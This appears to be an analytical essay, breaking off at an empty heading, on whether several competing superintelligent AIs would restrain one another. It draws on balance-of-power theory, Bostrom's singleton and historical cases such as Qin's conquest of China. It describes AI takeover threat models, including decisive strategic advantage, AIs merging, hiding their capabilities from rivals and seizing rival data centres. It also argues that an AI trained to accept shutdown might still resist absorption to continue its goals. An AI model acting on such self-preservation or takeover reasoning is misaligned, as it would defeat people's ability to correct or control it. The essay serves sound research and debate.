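# Would a world of many competing superintelligent systems be stable?

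## The claim that many powerful AIs would restrain each other

A superintelligent system is an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The systems relevant here also make plans and act on them without waiting for instructions. Nobody has built one yet, but philosophers, engineers and company founders have argued for more than twenty years about how many there are likely to be, and whether people would be safer with one or with several. A common answer is that several would be safer because each would have reasons to stop the others from taking over, much as European states for centuries kept any one of them from ruling the rest.

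In late 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and are similar in capability. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download, are some months behind. Developers also run large teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. If this pattern lasted, several superintelligent systems might arrive at about the same time.

### One decision-maker or several

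The claim rules out a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world government, democratic or not, might be a singleton, and so might a machine. Bostrom would also count a world of many separate minds as a singleton if all advanced minds came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code that enforced itself spread to every one of them. So having many AIs may not be enough to prevent a singleton.

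A multipolar world is one in which no single AI or other agent takes over, according to *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, places such worlds on a spectrum from a single AI under one global authority to a loose network of AIs, people and hybrids under shared rules. A world with a few governments, each running its own national AI project, falls somewhere in the middle.

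Much of this vocabulary comes from the study of states, because superintelligent systems too strong for any court or army to overrule would relate to one another roughly as great powers do. A court can decide a dispute between two companies and police can enforce the ruling, but nobody can do either for two great powers. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning that there is no authority above the powers that could enforce agreements between them. Anarchy in this sense need not be disorderly, since states in it still trade, sign treaties and sometimes go decades without a war.

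A power here is a state or AI system strong enough that every other strong actor must take it into account. A state of this kind is usually called a great power. Polarity is the number of powers in a system. A system with one power is unipolar, with two bipolar, with three tripolar, and with more than three multipolar. Writers on AI tend to call any system with more than one power "multipolar", which hides an old dispute among scholars of the Cold War about whether two powers are safer than five.

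### Who holds the claim

The claim was part of the original case for OpenAI. In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. It wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes the sentence as ending "as is possible safely".

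OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, made this claim in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes at length. Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and that many was probably good. When Levy asked whether open AI might also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He worried more about one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reproduced in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), the founders had concluded over dinner that a large number of competing systems would provide checks and balances on each other.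 This was a reason for founding OpenAI, and Musk gave a version of it again when he launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023, warning against "a unipolar world where one company dominates" (Fortune, 2023).

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave perhaps the shortest version of this claim in a January 2024 TIME interview: "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He compared the good AIs to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which freely available AI would remove. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. This doesn't really meet the objection, because police can restrain people only from a superior position, which no one has under anarchy. LeCun also wanted the good side to always stay ahead, which would be superiority rather than a balance between equals.

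Altman and LeCun both rely on a majority of good AIs. The theory of rivalry between states needs no such majority: a selfish state may oppose a conqueror simply because it does not want to be next. David Brin, a novelist and futurist, comes closer to that idea. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, lists what would have to be in place. The strongest AIs must be separate individuals, because systems under one corporation or politburo cannot be rivals. They need rewards, perhaps memory and processing power, for exposing each other's faults. And AIs that grow large while behaving well should reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that the competition stays fair. (Brin says that this last part could be tricky.)

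Brin grants that some AI will try to cheat, and he agrees with a reader who wrote that competitive games need rules and referees. This concession considerably weakens his argument, because most of his own examples of successful competition (markets, democracy, science, courts and sports) depend on somebody who can penalise cheats. A referee able to break up an overgrown superintelligence would have to be stronger than the players, and it is hard to see who that could be. Brin (2026) nonetheless maintains that powerful AIs would restrain each other, calling reciprocal competition the only method that "ever tamed human predators". The idea that great minds could keep one another honest predates his essays. An article on the Foresight Institute site traces it to *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

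The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend a more guarded position in a 2023 draft. They mostly ask how many AIs that seek power for themselves would survive, using a model of how long attacks and defences take to prepare. They tentatively judge that several such AIs would be safer than one. They suggest that even a minority of friendly AIs might protect people, and that humanity might keep some influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do. But they acknowledge that if the AIs fought long, fruitless wars, humans might die as bystanders, and gambling on one AI's values could turn out to be safer.

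### Who doubts it

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex blog, answered Altman and Musk within a week. He imagined people in the 1920s so afraid of one nation monopolising the atomic bomb that they invent a bomb anyone can build from car parts, and post the instructions to every household. But a badly assembled one destroys the hemisphere. He argued first that if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks, equal access to the early versions would not make people equals afterwards. Second, the debate over who would use such an AI assumed that someone could control it, and no one knew how. Alexander accepted that the plan made sense if progress was slow and control easy. No developer has broken away from the rest as he feared, so his first argument looks weaker than it did in 2015, but the second still holds.

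Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the first superintelligent system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let it dominate the world, and use it to form a singleton. The obvious counterexample is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. Bostrom answers that what holds humans back may not hold back a machine. People are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, an example from Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. They also get confused, follow rules of thumb, and have trouble coordinating with their own side.

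In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) finds this claim plausible but incomplete. Wu points out that turning a breakthrough into control takes time, and that rivals need only enough strength to resist the leader, which they can usually acquire sooner than the strength to conquer it. That seems right about the atomic bomb, at least, since the Soviet Union did not have to overtake the United States to make conquest unattractive. It is much less clear whether it would be right about an attack through computer networks.

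Starting with several AIs would not guarantee that several remain, either. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also considers worlds that begin with many and end with one, through a second technological leap or a treaty that unites them. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 2019 posts on the forum LessWrong that AIs might coordinate far more easily than people do, for instance by merging into one system with a compromise set of goals, and that an AI whose copies share its values could run a much larger organisation than any human could. AIs with options like these may pursue them instead of holding each other in check.

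None of this makes a singleton attractive in itself. Bostrom thinks one is more likely than not and values its ability to end arms races, but he also warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. In a divided world, a badly run state may lose ground to its neighbours, its people can leave, and other states can show how to do better. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single authority would draw ruthless people to the top, and that rivals who saw a takeover coming might attack first. These are good reasons to fear a singleton, but they are not evidence that several superintelligent systems would restrain each other. Advocates of a multipolar world often treat them as if they were.

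### Instruments and independent actors

"Many AIs" can mean many states or companies that control AI, or many AIs that are powers themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is about states that build AI and fear their rivals' AI. It proposes a form of deterrence under which a state that sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead treat the AIs themselves as the competing powers. Some writers use both meanings. In Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a singleton may be an AI or the organisation that controls it, while the competitors in a multipolar world are states or corporations that hold the technology.

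If AIs obey governments, the history of great powers applies fairly directly, because officials still make the decisions. Those officials can lose an election or die in a war they start, and they need a living population. An AI that acts for itself may have no such need for people, which would leave humans as a third party to a rivalry between AIs. Companies are an intermediate case. They answer to courts today, but a company with a superintelligent system might not have to for long.

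A world could also pass from the first condition to the second without anyone choosing it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay about competition between nations, allows that AIs may be gathering power of their own during that competition. Introducing a 2025 interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez says this would end with a handful of superintelligent systems effectively controlling everything, including the robot armies and the information people see. A government in that position might still give orders but be unable to enforce them.

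### The argument in six premises

Defenders of the claim seldom set out their argument step by step. The argument, as reconstructed from their writing, needs six premises. Each must be tested separately for AIs that act for states or firms and for AIs that act for themselves.

1. Several systems of comparable strength will exist and stay distinct. A close race between developers may supply the first half. The second is harder, because AIs might merge, and a great many copies of one model may behave as a single power.

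2. Each will oppose any other that threatens to dominate. It might prefer to join the strongest in return for a share, or to leave the cost of resistance to somebody else. If the AI is an instrument, this choice belongs to its government or owner.

3. The opposition will be strong enough. Willing opponents can still be too weak, or fail to combine.

4. No system can grow or strike too fast for it. This is where a sudden jump in ability, of the kind that Alexander and Bostrom feared, would do its damage.

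5. Rivalry will not turn into ruinous war. States have often stopped a would-be conqueror only by fighting one, at a terrible price.

6. The restraint will protect humans too. AIs could respect one another's shares of the world and treat people as nobody's concern. Inoue likens the competitive version of a multipolar world to Aristotle's oligarchy, in which a few rule for their own benefit.

The first four premises, if true, show only that several powers would survive, which is one of the things people mean by a stable world. Peace between those powers also requires the fifth premise, and human safety requires all six. An argument with this many premises is weaker than it looks, because someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, granted the ones before it, should give all six together a chance of about 53 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent includes cases where people might do well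 for reasons other than rivalry between AIs, such as living under a benign singleton or under AIs that never wished to dominate.

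## What counts as a stable system

Whether a group of superintelligent systems would be stable depends on whether "stable" means that the systems survive, that they stay at peace with each other, or that the people living among them stay safe. Writers on great powers have used the word in the first two senses. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) takes up a long debate about whether states are more stable when they are equally strong or when one is much stronger, where "stable" means that war is unlikely. The evidence was mixed when Powell wrote. Siverson and Tennefoss had found equality more stable, while Kim and Moul had found the opposite.

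Other scholars judge stability by survival. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), Wagner used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and found that two to five rivals could form a stable system even if one's gain was always another's loss. Wagner also found that conflict of interest helped. This makes more sense for survival than for peace, since rivals who each want everything have a strong reason to stop anyone else from getting it.

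### Definitions from the study of states

Kenneth Waltz, probably the most influential theorist of great-power rivalry, defined stability narrowly in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Under his definition, a system has structural stability if it remains anarchic and the number of principal powers does not change in a way that matters. A change matters if it should lead us to expect states to behave differently. A fall from six powers to five probably would not matter, but a fall from three to two would, because neither remaining power would have a third equal to ally with. The system can remain stable when particular powers decline, as long as others replace them.

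Under this definition, a system can be stable even if it has wars. Waltz admitted that his essays of 1964 and 1967 had wrongly treated peace as part of stability. He was right to correct this, because if a system must be peaceful to count as stable, nobody can use history to find out whether stable systems are peaceful.

*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive, and that large-scale war does not occur. It also defines stability for a single nation, as the probability that the nation stays independent with its territory intact and without much danger of a "war for survival". A system can be stable even if one of its nations is not, because only most of the members have to survive.

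Deutsch and Singer contrasted this with an older idea from Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician who studied arms races. Richardson called a system stable if it would return to its equilibrium after a disturbance, as a ball does in a bowl. The idea is useful for AI because, even without a record of superintelligent rivals to study, we can at least ask whether the others would catch up if one pulled ahead.

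Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) distinguished two kinds of stability. A system has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if shares of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, explains that a resource-stable system must also have system stability, because it is "frozen" and no member's resources can fall to zero. A system can, however, have system stability without resource stability.

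A small example in the manner of these models shows why. Suppose that A, B and C each have 100 units of strength, and that the stronger side in a war always wins and takes what the loser had. A and B could combine to divide C between them. C can save itself by handing 50 units to A, which then has 150, exactly half of the total. From then on neither B nor C will help A to take anything more, because an A with more than half could destroy them both. C has lost half its strength and is safe. (Anyone who relied on C for protection might be less pleased.)

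Van Belle tested predictions of this kind on people in a seven-player simulation of power politics, run many times over the internet, and measured stability by how many players remained at the end. A game of constant war would therefore count as perfectly stable if all seven players survived.

The exception for economic growth would be a serious gap for AIs, though it looks harmless when growth rates differ by a few per cent a year. If two AIs start out equal, and each year one doubles its resources while the other's grow by 50 per cent, the faster one has 81 per cent of the total after five years and about 95 per cent after ten, even though neither has taken anything from the other. This could count as resource stability under the 1989 definition until the weaker AI could no longer defend itself. Van Belle's stricter wording allows no change in the distribution of power.

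### Survival and a say for humans

All these definitions are about powers, and none mentions people separately. This did little harm when every power was a state that depended on its people. But AIs that act for themselves may not need people, so human safety requires its own definition.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three ways things could go permanently wrong. Humans could die out, civilisation could collapse with no prospect of recovery, or humanity could lose all meaningful influence over its future and any realistic means of regaining it. The third might happen while people were alive and prosperous. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people in that condition as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also distinguish two degrees of economic disempowerment. In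 relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have a shrinking influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that is rich overall, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

A system is stable for humans if humanity survives, if civilisation can recover from any damage, and if people keep some real influence over what happens to them or could realistically regain it. This is a low standard, since it sets no limit on how many people die, and a world in which one family held all the remaining human influence might barely meet it.

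### The definitions applied to hard cases

| Case | Structural stability | Deutsch and Singer | System stability | Resource stability | Stable for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1740–1815 | Yes | No | For the five powers at most | No | Yes, with millions dead |
| The Cold War while it lasted | Yes | Only if limited wars do not count | Between the two powers | Between the two powers, growth aside | Yes, at some risk of nuclear war |
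| The end of the Cold War | No | No, though without a large war | No | No | Yes |
| All AIs peacefully merge | No | No | No | No separate shares remain | Depends on the merged AI's goals |
| AIs keep the peace, humans have nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |

By one calculation, the European great powers were at war in 64 years of the eighteenth century. Van Evera's *Great Wars of European History* lists the largest wars from 1740 onwards, including the War of the Austrian Succession, the Seven Years' War and the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Yet Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were great powers in 1740 and still were in 1815. Some lists include Spain until 1808, so the count takes some judgement, but Waltz would hardly count a drop from six to five as instability. The system did not have resource stability, however, because Prussia seized the province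 of Silesia from Austria in the 1740s and kept it.

System stability is harder to judge. Prussia survived fighting Austria, Russia and France together in the Seven Years' War, but it could not have guaranteed its own survival. By 1795, Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. Whether this breaks system stability depends on whether Poland was a member of the system. The same question applies to humans in a world of AIs. The destruction of humanity would make the system unstable by definition if humanity counts as a member, but the system could still be stable if only the AIs count.

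The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 a "long peace". According to an essay on E-International Relations, he meant that the system was stable, not that there was no violence. Gaddis himself wrote of "protracted and devastating limited wars" and wondered whether the period could fairly be called a peace. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea, which was surely a large-scale war. But the period had no central war, meaning a high-intensity war that draws in most of the powers and threatens the survival of at least one.

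If stability is a probability, the Cold War's 45 years without a central war are weaker evidence of it than they seem. If the chance of such a war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years would still have been 0.99^45, or about 64 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a fairly safe system, but also with one that would probably have failed within a century.

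The Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and most people could hardly have hoped for a better ending. It was nonetheless a failure of structural stability, because the number of powers fell from two to one, leaving only the United States. In a 2000 essay, Waltz still treated a fall to two powers or one as a significant change, but he held that changes of polarity had not transformed the system, because there was still no authority above the states. This is hard to reconcile with his 1979 definition, under which stability required both that anarchy persist and that the number of powers not change significantly.

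A peaceful merger of all the AIs would end anarchy among them and leave only one. It would breach three of Deutsch and Singer's four conditions, satisfying only the one that requires the absence of war. Yet Karl Deutsch had earlier treated union as one way for states to achieve peace. His 1957 study of "security communities", groups whose members have a real assurance that they will not fight each other, included both unions and groups of independent states, as Kupchan (2010) recounts in *How Enemies Become Friends*. Deutsch found the looser groups easier to create and keep, because their members gave up less autonomy. AIs that can merge more completely than states might find union easier, and they could reach peace through a merger that a theorist of structural stability would call a breakdown.

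The most troubling case is a lasting peace among AIs that leaves humans with nothing. Such a system could satisfy every definition of stability made for states, because no power disappears, none dominates and there are no wars. This could happen without any attack on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has long gone to labour. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens, whether or not the AIs were at peace.

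### Which sense each premise needs

The premise that several comparable AIs will exist and stay distinct depends on structural stability. A merger would make the premise false even if every AI agreed to the terms, but replacing one AI with another of similar strength would not.

Deutsch and Singer's condition that no single member becomes dominant is the relevant test for the premise that each AI will oppose a would-be dominator. A system can meet this condition even if its members fight or their shares change. For the opposition to be strong enough as well, the system needs only a weak form of system stability, in which a few AIs may be eliminated as long as the rest can still stop the strongest. Which AIs are eliminated would matter more to people, since they might lose the one protecting them.

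The premise about speed is that no AI can grow or strike too fast for the others to respond. Resource stability comes closest to what this premise requires. But the premise allows shares to change for any reason, provided they change slowly, and this limit applies even when growth is the only cause. A definition that exempts growth would miss the danger that Alexander and Bostrom feared, which is very fast growth.

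The premise that rivalry will not turn into ruinous war requires peace in Deutsch and Singer's sense, or at a minimum the absence of a central war. Avoiding a central war may not be enough for humans, because a war that threatened no AI's survival might still ruin the farmland and power supplies that people depend on. The last premise, that the AIs' restraint of one another will protect people, requires stability by the human definition, because no other kind of stability guarantees that protection.

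## How rivals combine against a would-be dominator

If one superintelligent system began to grow more powerful than the rest, the others would stop it only if they were both willing and able. Political scientists say a power is balancing when it builds up its own strength or finds allies to check a stronger or more threatening power. States have had opportunities to balance for several thousand years, and historians can say roughly how often they tried and how often it worked.

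### Why states are expected to balance

Waltz gave the best-known account of how states balance against a leader in chapter 6 of *Theory of International Politics*. It requires only that states want to survive, whatever else they want, and that they live under anarchy, so nobody will rescue a state that fails to look after itself. When one state pulls ahead, the others have reason to worry about what it might do later, even if it has behaved well so far. They can raise more money and soldiers or devise better strategies, which Waltz called internal balancing. They can also strengthen their own alliance or weaken the other side's, which he called external balancing. They also tend to imitate whatever made the leader successful, because a state that keeps to older methods will probably lose to one that doesn't.

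These states don't have to want a balance of power for one to form, just as shopkeepers don't have to want the low prices that competition brings. So the theory could apply even to AIs with unpleasant goals, as long as they want to survive.

Waltz's prediction is weaker than people often assume. He expected a balance of power to return after a disruption, but he did not expect any particular balance to last. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he also accepted that the theory cannot predict how long the return will take. His examples are the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, all of which involved major wars.

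### Four AIs and the temptation to stand aside

Suppose four AIs, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of the world's computing power. Suppose also that strength depends only on computing power, and that the stronger side wins and takes what the loser had. A wants to dominate and attacks B first.

| Who resists A | Their strength | A's strength |
|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 45 | 40 |
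| B and D | 40 | 40 |
| B alone | 25 | 40 |

The three weaker AIs can easily stop A if they all resist. But resisting uses computing power that could have gone into growth, and A may retaliate. D can see that B and C would win without its help. C might hope that B and D will fight A to a draw that weakens all three. If C and D both stand aside, B fights alone and loses. A then holds 65 per cent, and C and D together hold only 35, too little to stop A even if they now see the danger clearly.

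C and D were free riding, which means leaving others to oppose a common threat. Writers on international relations usually call this buck-passing. A can also encourage free riding. If A offered C five of B's 25 points in return for help, C would end up with 25, more than it had ever held, but A would have 60 and C would survive only as long as A allowed it to.

A superintelligent C would presumably see this trap, since the arithmetic is simple. But intelligence does not settle who should take on the burden of resisting, because D is right that B and C can manage without its help. C and D might each hold out for the other to commit first, and two very capable bargainers could do this for longer than B can survive.

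The example also assumes that allies fight as well together as a single AI with their combined strength. If B, C and D lost a third of their strength to poor coordination, their 60 points would be only as effective as 40. B could wreck its own data centres before losing them, but this wouldn't help C and D much, because A would still have 40 of the remaining 75 points, or 53 per cent. C and D would have 35 between them, so B would also have to destroy at least five of A's points for them to match A.

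Waltz explained the 1930s in much this way in his 1979 book. British and French leaders could hope that, if they stayed out, Germany and the Soviet Union would balance each other or fight to the finish. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and left Britain and France to fight Germany without him. With several powers involved, it was unclear who should deal with the threat. Internal balancing was also slow. In his 2000 essay, Waltz recalls the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin saying that a call for rearmament in 1935 would have lost his party the next election.

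A coalition did defeat Germany in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union joined it only after Germany invaded, and the United States only after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. These two strongest members were resisting attacks, which some scholars don't count as balancing. The distinction would matter if a superintelligent system's first attack could leave its rivals unable to fight back.

### Land powers and sea powers

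The theory that rivals combine against a would-be dominator fits Europe best. It predicts that alliances against the leader become larger and more frequent as the leader's share of power grows. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared great-power alliances in Europe over the last five centuries with those in the global maritime system, where the strongest navy leads. Great powers often allied against the leader in Europe but did so much less often at sea, where greater concentrations of power went with fewer and smaller coalitions. States were more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

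*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) adds that European powers balanced systematically only against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, not against every leading land power.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so other states have less to fear from them and often something to gain. A leading AI might well resemble a sea power in this way. If it sold cheap medicines and engineering widely, its customers would have little reason to join an alliance against it, and rivals might depend on its products too. But an AI might be able to switch the same computers from trade to attack in an afternoon, whereas Britain could not have conquered Austria with its navy. It would have needed a large army, which takes years to raise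 and is hard to hide.

### How Qin swallowed its rivals

Ancient China is the most awkward case for the theory. In 656 BC the state of Qi led an alliance against the southern state of Chu, which was then expanding northwards. Over the next three centuries one state after another tried to dominate the system, and each fell back, either because others combined against it or because it had conquered more than it could hold. Someone making Waltz's argument in 357 BC would have had about three hundred years of evidence for it, but by 221 BC Qin had conquered all the other states.

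In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui explains how this happened. Qin was a fairly weak state on the western edge of the system until it began a series of reforms in 356 BC. It gave land to all registered men and taxed away almost everything they produced above subsistence. It conscripted the whole male population and replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, whose reach extended to individual households. Other states had tried some of these reforms, but Qin carried them out more thoroughly.

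Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals formed alliances in response only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but did too little damage to stop its rise.

The six other leading states had every reason to combine, but they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. It was also far from obvious that Qin was the main danger. Qi was stronger until about 288 BC, and an alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC, removing the one state that had been ahead of Qin. According to Hui, Qin became the unmistakable threat that year, 72 years after the reforms began. Even then Zhao, the one rival still strong enough to resist, agreed to a truce in 279 BC that left Qin free to attack Chu without having to guard its rear. Qin attacked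 Zhao in 262 BC. By 257 BC it held about half the territory in the system, and the six others combined could no longer match it, much as C and D could no longer match A.

Qin also worked to keep its enemies apart. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six li. In 247 BC an alliance under a single general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king believed it and dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks that unification became more or less inevitable only after this, which suggests that the outcome could still depend on one king believing a rumour.

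Hui argues that Europe stayed divided partly because its would-be conquerors were bad at conquest. The early ones, France and the Habsburgs, hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but wrecked the state's finances, and even the winner of a war could seldom hold what it had taken. Napoleon, who inherited conscription and a much stronger administration from the French Revolution, came close to succeeding. But half of the 600,000 troops he sent against Russia in 1812 came from allies who could change sides, whereas Qin raised the 600,000 it sent against Chu from its own population.

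Some scholars think overexpansion, rather than balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui answers that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and friends too, so the outcome depends on how well the conqueror plans those attacks. This seems right to me in only some cases, since Napoleon could have chosen a better time to invade Russia. But neither these scholars nor Hui credits balancing alone for Europe's survival.

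If Europe's conquerors failed because they administered conquests poorly, their failure is a bad guide to AIs. An AI that seized a rival's data centres might have them working for it within days, and the processors would not rebel as Qin's own subjects did. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC after these rebellions, although later dynasties reunited the empire.

### Balancing in the rest of world history

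Qin does not appear to be an isolated case. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth tested balance-of-power theory on eight cases from outside modern Europe in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), ranging from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD. They looked at both behaviour and outcomes, because states might have tried to balance and failed. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system, so an alliance against a troublesome neighbour did not qualify. They found that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means that one state controls the foreign policies of others.

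Free riding and uncertainty each explain part of this. When several states look capable of domination, efforts to hold back one may help another, as happened with Qi and Qin. A state may also side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor because the neighbor is the more immediate danger, and so help the eventual conqueror. Imitation is also harder than Waltz suggested, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt some people at home badly, and those people resist.

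The case studies overlap with the Chinese evidence. Hui wrote the book's chapter on China and was one of nine contributors to a companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), so adding Qin to the eight cases as a ninth would count it twice. The standard for domination is also fairly loose. Kaufman and colleagues class a system as mainly hierarchical if one state controls most of it, so Rome qualifies despite having the Parthian Empire on its border. No ancient empire was close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but that should not reassure anyone about AI if the main obstacles were distance and slow messengers.

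Newcomers have also helped preserve balances of power. Kaufman and colleagues cite Ludwig Dehio's argument that Europe's balance survived because powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining the opposition to the strongest state at the centre. A system of AIs that already covered the planet would have no edges from which new powers could come. New AIs could still enter, but someone would have to build them, and a leader close to domination would have good reason to prevent that.

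Balancing did occur outside Europe. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three systems of three powers each, one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in East Asia, in the third and sixth centuries AD. It finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. This makes sense, because with only two of them, neither could easily leave the balancing to the other. But when one power suddenly declined, the other two raced to prey on it. Both East Asian systems ended with China under one ruler.

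### What defenders of the theory reply

By 2000 the United States had been the only superpower for nearly a decade, and no alliance had formed against it. Waltz replied that a new balance would take time, because the end of the Cold War, unlike earlier great wars, had not left enough strong states to form one quickly. He expected other powers to catch up, naming China, Japan, a European coalition and eventually Russia as candidates, and thought the delay would look brief to historians. He was largely right about China, which he expected to become a great power without trying very hard. But China's rise is only weak evidence that states balance against a dominant power, since China would have wanted to grow rich whether or not it feared the United States.

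According to Kaufman and colleagues, other defenders of the theory think a would-be dominator's neighbours are more likely to balance against it than distant states are, because neighbours are in more danger and can fight from prepared defences. These defenders also think strong states are more likely to balance than weak ones, which may hide or join the winner because their contribution would make little difference. Levy and Thompson restrict the theory further, to Europe and perhaps some other self-contained systems on land.

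These replies make the theory more accurate but less useful to anyone who hopes that AIs will restrain each other. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of recent books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded that at best a "weak" variant could be saved. His summary for the academic blog Duck of Minerva, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), explains that this variant keeps Waltz's mechanisms but drops his predictions about how the whole system will turn out. States under pressure do arm, ally and imitate, but nobody can infer from this that a balance will result. The claim that AIs will restrain each other depends on that inference. The balance would also have to hold every time if a superintelligent system that won once could prevent any rival from ever arising again, so a theory that predicts a new balance at some unknown date would offer little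 reassurance.

### What an AI would need in order to balance

Before AIs could combine against a leader, they would have to notice the threat. Qin's reforms were public, and its neighbours still misjudged them for decades. Rivals might estimate a leader's computing power from its purchases of chips and electricity, but a discovery that doubled what those chips could do might leave no trace. Superintelligent systems would be far better than Chinese kings at drawing conclusions from scraps of evidence, but the leader would also be far better at hiding the evidence, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

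An AI would also have to care about its own survival, or about something that depends on its survival. Waltz could assume this of states. But a developer might train an AI to accept being switched off or replaced, so that people can correct it more easily. Such an AI would not resist absorption for its own sake. It might still resist so that it could continue its work, since almost any goal is easier to pursue if one continues to exist. But a dominator could weaken this motive by promising to carry on the work. So a trait that makes an AI safer for its owners could make it a worse member of a coalition, unless the owners ordered it to resist.

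Where AIs are instruments, their owners' wish to survive is what matters. Governments mostly want to survive. Companies are less dependable, because shareholders may gladly sell to the strongest competitor at a good price, which citizens have rarely been able to do with their state. In the example, A might buy B instead of attacking it.

Finally, the AI would have to find allies in time. Suppose that in the four-AI example, A's computing power doubles every year while that of the others grows by half. A's share rises from 40 per cent to 47 after one year and 54 after two, without any attack or purchase. Qin's rivals wasted the 27 years between recognising the danger and losing the ability to match it. B, C and D would have less than two years. If European powers are any guide, they might not start looking for allies until A was close to dominating.

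AIs acting for themselves could negotiate quickly, perhaps in seconds, and could put their forces under one command more easily than jealous kings could. But each would have to trust that its allies had not already accepted a better offer from the leader, which could make such offers just as fast. A coalition would also have more places where secrets could leak than a single leader would. Rivals might catch up faster by imitating the leader than by working on their own, particularly if they could get hold of its model and copy it outright.

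AIs acting for governments would be slowed by human decisions. Ministers would have to agree that A was dangerous, persuade their voters to pay, and settle who should go first. Britain and France lost several years this way in the 1930s. Governments could save some of that time by agreeing beforehand what share of computing power, or what kind of act, would count as a bid for domination, and what each of them would then contribute. D would still be tempted to stay out, but it would have to break a promise to do so.

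## Whether two, three or many powers are safer

Balancing by alliance takes at least three powers, because a state that wants to combine against a leader needs an ally. Beyond that, the history of balancing offers little evidence about how many powers there should be. Political scientists argued about the number throughout the Cold War, and the two classic statements both appeared in 1964. Deutsch and Singer argued that war becomes less likely as the number of powers grows. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued that two is the safest number, and developed the case further in his 1979 book.

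### The case for many powers

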